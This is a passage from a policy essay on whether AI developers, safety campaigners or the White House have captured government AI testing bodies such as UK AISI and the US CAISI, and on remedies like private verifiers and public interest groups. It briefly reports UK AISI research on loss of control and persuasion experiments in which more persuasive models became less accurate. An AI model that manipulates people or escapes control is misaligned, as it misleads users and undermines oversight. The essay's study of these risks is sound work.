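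Some evidence points to the campaigners' influence. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close links to effective altruism, was funding AI advisers in Congress and federal agencies. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most useful ways to do good, and many of its members worry about AI catastrophes. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have singled out people at the evaluation organisation METR for their ties to the movement and to AI companies. One of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation after the investigation ended. METR says it takes no money from leading developers, and companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small.

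These links mattered less where advocates' concerns were easy to remove from the agenda, as they partly were in the American case. Both governments dropped "safety" from the names of their testing bodies, which a movement that controlled those bodies would have been unlikely to allow. The movement's influence is more visible in the bodies' work, especially UK AISI's research on loss of control, but that research is worth doing if the risk is real, whoever first asked for it. Carpenter and Moss define capture in terms of a regulated industry, but anyone who accuses campaigners of capture should meet the same standard and show that the public would be better off if testers studied something else.

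The complaints are also hard to combine into a single explanation. If developers got governments to focus on catastrophes in 2023, by 2025 they had either lost some of their control or changed their minds. Developers' interests also differ, since fears about open-weight models may suit companies with closed models but not companies that release their weights.

### Telling capture from agreement

Developers and testers may worry about the same risks because both have looked at the evidence. One way to check this is to see whether testers also measure risks that developers would rather ignore.

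Persuasion is a good example of a risk that a company and a government testing body have handled differently. OpenAI's safety framework listed it among the risks the company tracked most closely until April 2025, when OpenAI removed it and said it would address the problem in other ways, such as rules on political campaigning. UK AISI kept studying it. Later that year, researchers from the institute and several universities published experiments in which tens of thousands of people in Britain discussed politics with 19 AI models. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

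This is evidence that the institute can choose its own questions. The evidence would be stronger if the institute had published persuasion results for a named model just before the model's release, when the results could have embarrassed the developer or delayed the launch.

Testers could also compare their agenda with a list that neither developers nor safety charities helped to write. Suppose an outside panel picks ten risks it considers equally serious, and five of them appear in developers' frameworks. The testers examine all five of those but only one of the others. Seriousness can't explain the difference, but the difficulty of testing might, because two weeks of tests can't show how a model will affect jobs. If two of the four neglected risks are impossible to test before release, the testers should have to explain why they skipped the other two. They might have a good reason, such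 as a lack of staff, and a record of who proposed or opposed each test would help outsiders judge that.

An evidence-based agenda should also change when the evidence changes. UK AISI and Anthropic both investigated the Mythos 5 attack because something had clearly gone wrong, even though the findings must have been unwelcome to Anthropic.

NIST's guidance on uplift will soon provide a more systematic test. Once NIST publishes the final version, researchers can compare it with the draft and see which definitions changed and who had asked for the changes. They should count actual changes, because agencies often acknowledge comments without acting on them. Research by Alexander Love, cited by Tran and colleagues, found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

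Even this comparison would miss any influence on the draft itself. One of Wei's interviewees, from a European think tank, thought the very early stage of a proposal might matter most, because it determines what the draft looks like. To find out whether developers set the agenda for measuring uplift, researchers would also need to know whom NIST consulted before it started writing.

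## Is the trouble at the US testing centre industry capture or political control?

NIST's consultations on AI risk matter less if officials outside the agency decide what its testers may publish. In 2026 CAISI lost two directors and nearly stopped issuing reports, while the White House became more involved in running it. ABC News reports that critics fear both political interference and deference to the technology industry. The two can occur together, but only deference to industry could count as regulatory capture.

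### Two directors and a halt in publication

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre, but he lasted only four days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department picked somebody else during his onboarding. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the White House removed him, partly because of the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which also funds AI safety work.

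Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration, replaced Burns, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. At about the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre, Reuters reported in October, citing a senior Commerce official. They were Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. If this account is right, the White House did not have to impose its involvement on the Commerce Department.

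In May the Commerce Department removed details of the centre's new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation, Transformer reported.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can hack. The order gave this job to the Treasury and two security agencies and let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share results with developers and researchers. The same month, administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports while they carried out the order. This comes from Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources.

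The Associated Press dates Congress's questions about the missing reports to August, but Republican Senator Ted Budd had already raised the matter on 30 June. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) reproduces his letter, which asks for publication "to the extent possible". Budd addressed it to Cairncross and Kratsios instead of Lutnick, so he apparently thought the decision was theirs.

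Fall resigned on 20 July. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that his appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In early November the centre still had no permanent director, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, was filling in.

The White House says that on 1 August it finished a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). In September the administration reached a voluntary accord with six developers, and Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing". Daws (2026) writes in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, the official in charge of carrying out the accord, may let the industry set up its own organisation for safety and security standards.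 Such an organisation could take over some of the centre's work on standards. Five weeks after the accord, the Associated Press reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

In October a White House official said three senior people from the centre would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross, because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. All these sources are anonymous, but they include a defender of the change and people worried enough to hide their names, and they agree that reporting lines were moving towards the White House.

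### Four explanations

If developers wanted the centre to keep quiet, the halt should have helped them, and at least one should have asked for it. It is hard to see how they gained from it, since the bluntest reports the centre had been publishing were about Chinese models. Budd wanted more of these reports partly because they helped businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms". American developers lost free publicity when the reports stopped.

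A developer might accept that loss to avoid an embarrassing report on its own next model. The one clear exception to the halt, the July assessment of Kimi K3, fits this suspicion because Kimi K3 is a Chinese model. But no developer is known to have asked for silence about American models.

If the White House wanted control, we would expect it to take over decisions whether or not developers liked the results. Most of the events fit this pattern. *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, by Sy and Hudgins, reports that the administration cited security concerns when it forced Anthropic to disable a new model in June. According to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested the model days earlier, but its findings had little influence on the decision. Cairncross's office reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI.

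This explanation identifies who made the decisions but not whose interests they served. Transformer lists several business leaders among the people the president listened to on the Anthropic decision, and describes a White House economic adviser who pushed for more industry-friendly terms. Stigler's theory was about politicians from the start. An industry that wanted quieter testers might find it easier to persuade the White House than the scientists.

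According to Transformer's two sources, the centre kept testing but stopped publishing because officials told it to. A shortage of money or leaders would have led to fewer tests and late reports. Fall was still in charge when publishing stopped, so the empty director's post can't explain the halt. The centre also had a little more money than its basic budget, because a government technology fund had lent it $10 million over two years, bringing its 2026 funding to about $15 million.

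Lack of money may still explain why the centre seems to find less than its British counterpart. Transformer notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, in documents on their mid-2026 models, credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with finding none. But any classified findings wouldn't appear in those documents, so the comparison can't show whether the centre's testing was weak or its findings were kept secret.

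Security is the most respectable reason for the silence, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it. A detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help criminals, and the June order was about this kind of ability. But a government with only this motive would hide the dangerous details and publish the rest. The centre's earlier reports also covered subjects such as cost and adoption, which are no use to a hacker, and it is not obvious how the names of companies with testing agreements would help one. The centre also published its Kimi K3 report, which was about hacking, although officials may have thought this was safe because anybody could already study the model.

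The pause was supposed to last only until officials had carried out the order. They say they finished the review framework on 1 August, but three months later the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing. Security concerns probably explain why the pause began, but a wish for control better explains why it lasted and why the chain of command changed.

Political control isn't necessarily bad for the public. Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Elected governments are also entitled to direct their agencies. The danger is that a White House that negotiates with developers and wants American AI to succeed will also decide which of the developers' test results the public sees.

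### Carpenter and Moss's proof applied to the centre

The events at the centre meet some parts of Carpenter and Moss's three-part standard better than others.

**The public interest condition is met.** One possible benchmark is that the centre should publish the main findings of every test unless an official records a specific security reason, and publish the rest once the danger has passed. Opponents could challenge this, for instance by showing that developers would stop cooperating. Carpenter suggests taking the benchmark from legislation, but Congress hasn't written the centre's duties into law.

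**The criterion of a shift toward the industry is partly met.** The halt moved the centre away from that benchmark, unless officials have recorded good reasons that outsiders haven't seen. It is less clear that policy moved toward what developers wanted. The administration disabled one company's model and, according to Transformer, delayed another's. The September accord looks friendlier to developers because it leaves them to police themselves, but it didn't replace a binding rule with a weaker one, since testing was also voluntary under President Biden.

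**The criterion of action and intent by the industry is partly met for the framework, but whether it is met for the halt is unknown.** In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), wrote in July that the company was having "constructive discussions" with the administration about the testing framework, along with other developers and business groups. So at least one developer helped to shape the rules for its own testing. That isn't evidence that it asked for secrecy or wanted a worse test. No comparable public evidence shows that developers were involved in the halt, Burns's removal or the new reporting line.

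The charge of industry capture is therefore unproven, mainly because there is too little evidence of what developers did. Anthropic's rivals might have welcomed Burns's removal, for example, but that does not show that they arranged it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

Developers' public proposals are the best evidence of what they want from the centre, though companies choose what to say in public. In June, OpenAI and Anthropic set out plans for federal oversight. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for a permanent centre with legal authority, enough funding, competitive pay and access to classified computers. Anthropic (2026) relies more on independent evaluators, with a government agency to enforce the rules, and presents the power to block a model as one of several options.

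| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main tester | The federal centre, before public release | An independent evaluator, perhaps later the government |
| If a model looks dangerous | The centre recommends fixes and the developer decides | An agency could fine the developer or stop further releases, possibly only through a court |
| If testers run out of time | The developer may release the model without penalty | Too little time for a proper evaluation could count as a violation |
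| Who publishes | The developer discloses the findings and its response | The evaluator publishes its own review |
| State laws on the same risks | Congress overrides them once a federal framework is in place | Congress overrides them only if federal rules are at least as strong as Anthropic's strongest proposals |

Much of OpenAI's plan fits Stigler's theory of regulatory capture. It would give the company an official examination that can't stop a release. Federal agencies would use only advanced AI systems that had gone through a recognised safety evaluation, so the evaluation would become a condition of selling to the government. The testers would also have a deadline, after which developers could legally release a model without a completed test. If the centre could finish 12 evaluations a year and developers released 30 models that needed one, 18 could go out without a completed test.

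The plan might also burden rivals. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) compares the audits and tests to a "tollbooth" that a start-up would reach just as it began to compete with the leaders. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* similarly says that OpenAI's later requests cover only things that well-funded developers already do. OpenAI says it wants to spare start-ups by covering only the most capable systems, but Khan objects that OpenAI doesn't say where the threshold would be or who would pay.

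Anthropic's proposed rules would apply only to developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development. Most start-ups would fall well below those thresholds, so the plan would be a weak barrier to entry.

### Federal testing and state laws

Federal pre-emption means a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. It would be valuable to developers because California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on the most advanced models, and other states could pass stricter ones. OpenAI openly links pre-emption to testing. It wants a single national framework in which Congress gives the centre a formal role and overrides state laws on the same risks. Lehane adds that states shouldn't carry out "highly technical reviews" that federal experts could do better.

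OpenAI says state laws should give way once a federal framework is "in place", but that compulsory testing should wait until the centre has enough expertise. If "in place" means that Congress has passed the law, states could lose their powers years before the federal tests were ready. Khan calls this the main danger, because California's law is already in force and some of the tests that would supplement it don't yet exist.

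The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft House bill from June, also combined an override of state AI laws with funding for the centre. The override would last three years, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026), and Transformer reports that the bill would authorise $100 million for the centre. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal proposal yet for advanced AI but thought the sweeping override would make it do more harm than good. Most Democrats also found the override too broad, which in Transformer's view all but ended the bill's chances in the current Congress.

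The administration was attacking state AI laws before it showed much interest in testing. In April xAI sued Colorado over the state's AI law, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and that a court blocked enforcement three days after that. A developer clearly acted in this case and the federal government helped it, but neither needed the testing centre. In Peltzman's terms, politicians might be offering worried voters federal testing in exchange for giving up state laws.

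### The case for taking developers at their word

A company that builds powerful models also has ordinary reasons to want competent government testers. The testers have access to secrets about weapons and foreign hackers that no developer has, and they can find dangers before a customer does. If one developer caused a disaster, the others would suffer too.

Some of OpenAI's requests are hard to explain as attempts to win an easy endorsement. Under its proposal, a developer would have to publish the testers' findings and its response to them, and OpenAI rejects blanket protection from lawsuits over severe harm. Stigler's theory predicts that developers will ask for bigger testing budgets more eagerly than for compulsory publication, but OpenAI asked for both. However, developers would publish the findings themselves and could choose which ones to stress.

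In September OpenAI also backed four California bills, including ones on independent safety assessments and standards for auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. OpenAI hopes that similar state laws will become the model for a national one, which may explain why it supports them rather than simply opposing state regulation. Such laws may also require it to change little. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the state laws that passed mirror what companies already do, while the strictest proposals failed.

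Anthropic's proposals are harder for Stigler's theory to explain. Although Trump wanted Congress to override state AI laws, the company asked Congress to leave them alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). It also suggested ways for the government to block models, including Anthropic's own. Anthropic may expect to pass tests that its rivals would fail. It also proposed that an agency must treat all developers alike and answer to the courts, which would benefit the company because the administration had treated it roughly. Even so, a company that cared only about avoiding burdens would be unlikely to propose so many.

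OpenAI's plan probably reflects both self-interest and sincerity. The staff, money and classified computers OpenAI asks for would improve testing whatever its motive. The release deadline and the override of state laws deserve more suspicion, because they would help OpenAI even if the testing turned out badly.

### Records and testimony that would decide

The most useful evidence would be the June instruction to stop publishing and the messages that led to it. If a developer had asked for publication to stop shortly before the instruction, the case for capture would be much stronger. A memo from the security agencies listing specific dangers would support the security explanation. If political aides wrote the instruction without hearing from developers or the security agencies, political control would be the most likely motive.

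A list of the reports that the centre finished but didn't publish would help almost as much. Suppose it had finished ten, six on American models and four on Chinese ones, and officials released only the Chinese four. They would then need a security reason for withholding the six that didn't also apply to the four. If they had also withheld reports favourable to American companies, protecting those companies would be a less likely motive.

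*Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), from the non-profit Protect Democracy, asked on 7 August for the complete text of the review framework, the names of the companies taking part and the legal authority the government was relying on. The group sued four government offices on 1 September and reached an agreement with the administration later that month. Cairncross's office has since declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal is weak evidence for any of the explanations, because the White House might refuse whether it was protecting security, its own power or a developer.

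Congress could ask for testimony instead. Burns could say who told him to leave and what reason they gave. Fall could say whether he objected to the halt, whether any developer had complained to him about a report, and whether his job really was temporary from the start. Lutnick could explain why he invited the White House to help run a centre in his own department. Congress could hear any classified testimony in private.

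OpenAI's bargain links the centre's role to state laws, and developers' motives would be easier to judge if Congress handled the two separately. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a smaller House bill, would write the centre's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Lobbying records and letters to members of Congress would show how hard OpenAI and other developers worked for a bill like this that left state laws alone.

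## Does the risk of capture call for abolishing, replacing or protecting these bodies?

Governments have to decide how much money and power to give a testing body before records can show whether industry has captured it. The theories of capture point to different decisions. Economists in Stigler's tradition would limit what the state can offer an industry. Carpenter and Moss would first ask how much harm the capture does, and Kwak would change whom officials meet and listen to.

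### Giving the state less to sell

If industries acquire regulation as Stigler described, a government can protect the public by having fewer favours to hand out. Moss and Carpenter recall that deregulation was the favourite cure for capture until fairly recently, and that many people thought it was the only one. Deregulation made sense for airlines because the Civil Aeronautics Board could keep out competitors, a power that established airlines would value.

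A testing body can't keep out newcomers or fix prices, so it has much less to offer companies than a regulator that can. Abolishing it would relieve developers of scrutiny and take away little else, so a developer that had captured a government might itself ask for abolition.

Stigler's theory is more useful as a warning about new powers. OpenAI's plan would tie federal purchases to a recognised evaluation, giving developers more reason to influence which models the testers examine and how soon. A government that took Stigler seriously could keep the tests without making federal purchases, legal immunity or the override of state laws depend on them.

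Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, also worries about capture by other industries. He expects AI to threaten the interests of lawyers, doctors, teachers, banks and media companies, which are among the most powerful groups in American politics. A central AI regulator would give them all one place to lobby. They might, for example, ask it to require that a licensed professional check an AI model's work. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts in the open.

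This is a good argument against a regulator with broad powers, but a weak one against a body that only tests. Lawyers gain nothing by changing a report on whether a model can break into a computer network. Ball himself wants developers to give models to the government for national security tests before release. He also suggests putting the head of NIST or of the US testing institute on the commission that would oversee his alternative.

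### Measuring the capture before choosing a cure

Carpenter and Moss would abolish or replace an agency only if capture were strong. They also argue that scholars should find ways to reduce capture as well as identify it.

Moss and Carpenter accept that strong corrosive capture may require a government to replace the agency. The US Interior Department replaced the Minerals Management Service after the Deepwater Horizon spill, and France replaced its medicines regulator after a scandal over the diabetes drug Mediator. Moss and Carpenter don't say whether the new agencies resisted industry any better. A new offshore regulator still has to hire people who know oil platforms, and a replacement for UK AISI would have to recruit from the same small research community.

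Where capture is weak, Moss and Carpenter warn reformers to take account of whatever has helped the agency resist it so far. Their collection suggests several ways to strengthen that resistance, mostly drawn from agencies that write rules. Some are of little use to testing bodies. For example, a court can overturn a badly reasoned rule, but it would have little to overturn in a report that binds nobody.

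Dividing power is more promising. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argued that separate regulators each hold only part of the information, which makes it harder for a company to collude with them. Drawing on McCarty's work, Moss and Carpenter caution that if officials' real problem is that they know too little, splitting them up may leave each group more dependent on industry. The UK and US institutes avoid some of this problem when they test the same model, since each keeps its own experts and neither can easily hide what the other has found.

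In his chapter, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar asks why three American public health agencies have been more independent of industry than the bureau that oversees gun dealers. Part of his answer is that the health agencies built up their own scientific expertise.

Publicity can also protect against capture. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste over the chemical industry's vehement objections, after news of contamination at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State. A testing body that can't publish its findings loses this protection.

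Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz recommend that agencies regularly review their old rules, because a company would then have to maintain its influence for years. Testers could similarly rerun a sample of old evaluations with newer methods, as long as developers still made the models available. A developer that had obtained a lenient finding would then have to obtain it again when its model was retested.

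### Changing whom officials meet and hear

Kwak proposes ways to limit cultural capture, though he suspects that it is harder to prevent than the traditional kind. Some of his proposals would also guard against economic capture. For instance, governments could lengthen the ban on former officials lobbying their old agencies, which would loosen the sense of shared identity between regulators and banks. Prosecuting bankers who had broken the law might reduce the prestige of finance.

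Kwak would also expose agencies to a wider range of views. An agency could invite competing groups to negotiate a proposed rule, appoint a public advocate to argue for consumers, or hire people from more varied backgrounds. It could also ask outside academics to examine its data, but Kwak acknowledges that officials may ignore them. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan told the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. The Fed's vice-chair and Larry Summers criticised him strongly, and the Fed didn't change its policy.

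Kwak's most practical idea for testers is probably the devil's advocate, an official whose job is to argue against the agency's preferred view. He cites an experiment on legal disputes in which making people list the weaknesses in their own case removed their bias in their own favour and made it easier to settle. A testing body could have one person argue that each finding is more serious than described in the draft. Testers could keep their friendships, but one who had softened a finding for a friend would have to defend the milder wording with evidence. The job should rotate, because colleagues may learn to ignore someone who always objects.

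Many experts in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* thought that targeted measures against cultural capture were largely hopeless. Kwak doesn't want to remove the human side of regulation, because close relationships help officials and companies share information and cooperate.

### Private verifiers and who chooses them

Ball proposes a market of private regulators instead of a central one. A government commission would license private organisations to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to take part. If users misused a certified developer's model and harmed somebody, the victim couldn't sue the developer unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

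Ball argues that a government regulator is a monopoly, and that people rarely trust monopolies to supply other things of such value. Politicians may also fail to fund the regulator. Export controls on AI chips often had support from both American parties, yet the bureau that enforces them was short of money and relied on outdated computer systems. Ball adds that developers may share secrets more readily with a neutral private body than with an agency that could use the information against them.

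Developers may choose the most lenient verifier. Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent verifier's licence, which would end the legal protection of every developer it had certified. A developer could therefore lose its protection after a disaster caused by another company using the same verifier, which gives it a reason to avoid verifiers known for leniency. This threat is weakest when most developers use the same lenient verifier, because the commission might hesitate to expose nearly the whole industry to lawsuits at once.

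Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, makes the main case against using private verifiers. Developers would usually choose and pay their verifiers, just as companies chose and paid the credit rating agencies that judged their securities before the 2008 crisis. A verifier that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and competition makes this worse. The government could police the verifiers, but to do that well it would need expertise and independence, and if it had both, it would have much less reason to use private verifiers.

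Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a danger has to pay for the damage, so it has a reason to judge accurately. In 1894, when electricity was new and they were paying for the buildings that burned, American fire insurers backed the testing organisation that became Underwriters Laboratories.

Weil admits that insurance works badly for extreme catastrophes. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more. An insurer that couldn't pay such a claim has no more at stake than a paid auditor. Weil would therefore keep public oversight for risks that premiums don't cover. These include some of the dangers that UK AISI studies, such as loss of control, so his plan would still need government testers, but for a narrower job.

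Private verification is already becoming policy. Weil describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026 that would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. In Fortune (2026), Freedman and Hadfield support the bill and note that drug companies don't have the final say on their own clinical trials. Connecticut has passed a law for a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers. Weil wrote in July that a Californian bill, SB 813, had failed, but Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reported in September that California had passed it and aimed to certify verifiers by 2028.

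The federal government has moved in the same direction without a law. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX will hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, even though her firm sells such assessments and could gain from stricter standards for its competitors.

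One answer is to stop developers from choosing their own auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers. Developers that opted in would pay fees to support the system. A plan in Tech Policy Press would have companies pay into a shared fund, which would select and pay the assessors. The suggested contribution is 0.05% of a company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for a top company.

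Both plans address Weil's objection about choice and payment. An auditor assigned neutrally can't win more work from a developer by pleasing it. But if joining is voluntary, a developer that expects a harsh auditor can stay out. The clearinghouse would also become a target for influence, since whoever controlled accreditation could exclude strict auditors.

Auditors would also depend on developers for access. For example, OpenAI paid for the credits behind the $400,000 worth of AI tokens that METR used to investigate a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, Stan reported in September. Wei and colleagues add that private auditors can absorb the industry's outlook as officials can, partly because they attend the same events. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects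 people.

### A public interest group inside the process

In 1991, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed tripartism, which adds a public interest group as a third party to the dealings between a regulator and a company. The group sees the information the regulator sees, takes part in the process, and can take action against violations if the regulator doesn't. A company would then have to win over the group as well as the officials. Because a company might succeed, Ayres and Braithwaite wanted several groups to compete for the role. According to Kwak, this competition should limit the risk of capture.

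The invented example of a developer facing a 60-day delay suggests how much competition that might take. The developer would save £40 million if the testers softened a finding, and buying the official would cost £2 million. Suppose each group reading the file has an even chance of noticing and exposing the change. With three groups, the chance that all of them miss it is one in eight, so the softened report is still worth £5 million on average. With five groups, it is worth £1.25 million, which is less than buying the official would cost. This assumes that the groups work independently, but groups with the same funder and training might all miss the same thing.

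Daniel Schwarcz studied a similar arrangement in American insurance regulation, where some states support consumer representatives. According to Moss and Carpenter's summary of his findings, these programmes work best when the representatives share a purpose and focus and their organisations have both legitimacy and expertise. The political scientist Gunnar Trumbull is more hopeful than Stigler about such groups. He argues that consumers and other scattered interests organise more often than economists expect, and that their legitimacy gives them considerable influence.

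Schwarcz's conditions would be hard to meet in AI testing. Groups that worry about loss of control, discrimination or excessive regulation don't share a purpose, and those with the most technical expertise often belong to the same community as the testers. A government could give the seat to different groups for different tests, such as a bank security association for tests of hacking and a patients' organisation for tests of medical advice.

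Secrecy is another obstacle, because a group needs the raw results to catch a softened report, and some of those results could help criminals. Members could get security clearances, but fewer groups could then compete, and the cleared members couldn't tell the public everything they saw.

The British and American testing bodies also don't enforce rules, so a group would have no violations to pursue. It could instead have the right to attach a dissent to any report. Full tripartism would suit the EU AI Office better, since developers have legal duties in the EU that they can violate.

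### Whether testers should be immune to influence

Most of these remedies are based on the assumption that less influence is better, but Tai (2016) argues in *Regulatory capture and quality* that a regulator nobody can influence may be worse for the public, because industry will have less reason to give it information.

In Tai's model, a political leader chooses an official to make policy, and an industry can pay to shift the official's preferences towards its own. It can do this through pure rent-seeking, such as lavish hospitality, which only changes the official's sympathies. Or it can produce information, which shifts the official's preferences but also makes policy better informed. The industry will produce more information if it expects some influence in return.

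The leader is therefore generally better off with an official who starts out more opposed to the industry than the leader is, and whom industry can sway only by supplying useful information. An official who shares the leader's views and never changes them is usually a worse choice.

A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose a tester rates how serious a model's risks are on a scale of 0 to 100. Her rating can be wrong because she leans towards leniency or strictness, or because she lacks information. If b is her lean and σ is the typical size of the error from missing information, her average squared error is

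b² + σ²

The developer's studies reduce σ from 10 to 6, but dealing with the developer also makes her 6 points more lenient.

| Tester | Final lean (b) | Error from missing information (σ) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immune to influence, neutral at the start | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Open to influence through studies, neutral at the start | −6 | 6 | 72 |
| Open to influence through studies, 6 points too strict at the start | 0 | 6 | 36 |
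| Open to influence through hospitality, neutral at the start | −6 | 10 | 136 |

The persuadable tester does better than the immune one because she gains more from what she learns than she loses in neutrality. If the studies came with a shift of more than 8 points, the immune tester would be the better choice, unless the persuadable tester had started out strict enough to offset the shift.

Reiss (2014) reaches a similar view without a model, arguing that industry often has information nobody else has and is more willing to give it to a friendly regulator. Calling a close relationship "capture" therefore condemns it before anyone has looked at its benefits.

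Some of Tai's assumptions fit AI testing well. Developers have information that testers lack, they can choose how much to share, and sharing it takes staff time. Good relations with developers probably helped UK AISI get access to non-public tools and details of safeguards.

Other assumptions fit AI testing less well. Testers produce much of their own information by running the AI model, so a legal right of access could give them some of what they now get by being friendly with developers. In the theoretical model, information reduces uncertainty, but a developer may share only the results that favour it. It is also hard to find testers who will be influenced only by useful information, because the engineer who explains why a test failed may also be a friend.

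The biggest difference is that Tai's official makes policy, while testers report facts to ministers. Industry influence may lead a strict official to roughly the right policy, but it may leave an overly strict tester right on average and wrong about particular models. She may be too harsh on a developer that shares nothing and too lenient on one that shares a lot. Ministers couldn't correct for this unless they knew how much each developer had influenced her.

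Tai's argument is therefore a good reason to keep testers in contact with developers, but it only weakly supports choosing testers for their biases. A government can get some of the same information in other ways, such as requiring disclosure or making the testers' advice so useful that developers want to share.

### Matching remedies to mechanisms

Wei and colleagues also recommend different remedies for different kinds of influence. They want governments and civil society to develop their own technical expertise, and suggest fully funding NIST as one step. One interviewee said government ethics offices often know too little about jobs in AI to recognise a conflict of interest, so the researchers suggest more money and training for these offices. To limit companies' influence over the agenda, they would let other groups take part before officials write a first draft. They admit this could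 slow policy on a fast-moving technology.

Some remedies make other problems worse. For example, strict limits on hiring from industry reduce favouritism but make expertise scarcer, and letting more people read drafts makes secrets harder to keep. A government therefore needs to know which mechanism of capture it is trying to weaken.

| Mechanism | Remedies that act on it | What they leave untouched |
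|---|---|---|
| Favours and jobs | Keep testers away from past and prospective employers' models; make them sell shares in developers; let an oversight board inspect exceptions and changes to drafts | Developers can still lobby ministers, and testers can still favour friends |
| Threats to access | Give testers a legal right of access; agree publication rights before each test | Developers can still be slow to explain results, and governments can still silence testers |
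| Scarce expertise | Pay testers better and offer them long public careers; provide public computing for their own experiments | Closed models still run on developers' machines, and only developers know how they trained them |
| Shared identity | Recruit from other fields; appoint devil's advocates; hide developers' names from graders; get peer review from outside the AI research community | Friendships continue, and outside reviewers may defer to developers' prestige |
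| Framing of risk | Bring in public interest groups before the first draft; have an outside panel list risks to test; publish the reasons for skipping a test | People still disagree about which risks matter, and everyone may overlook the same danger |
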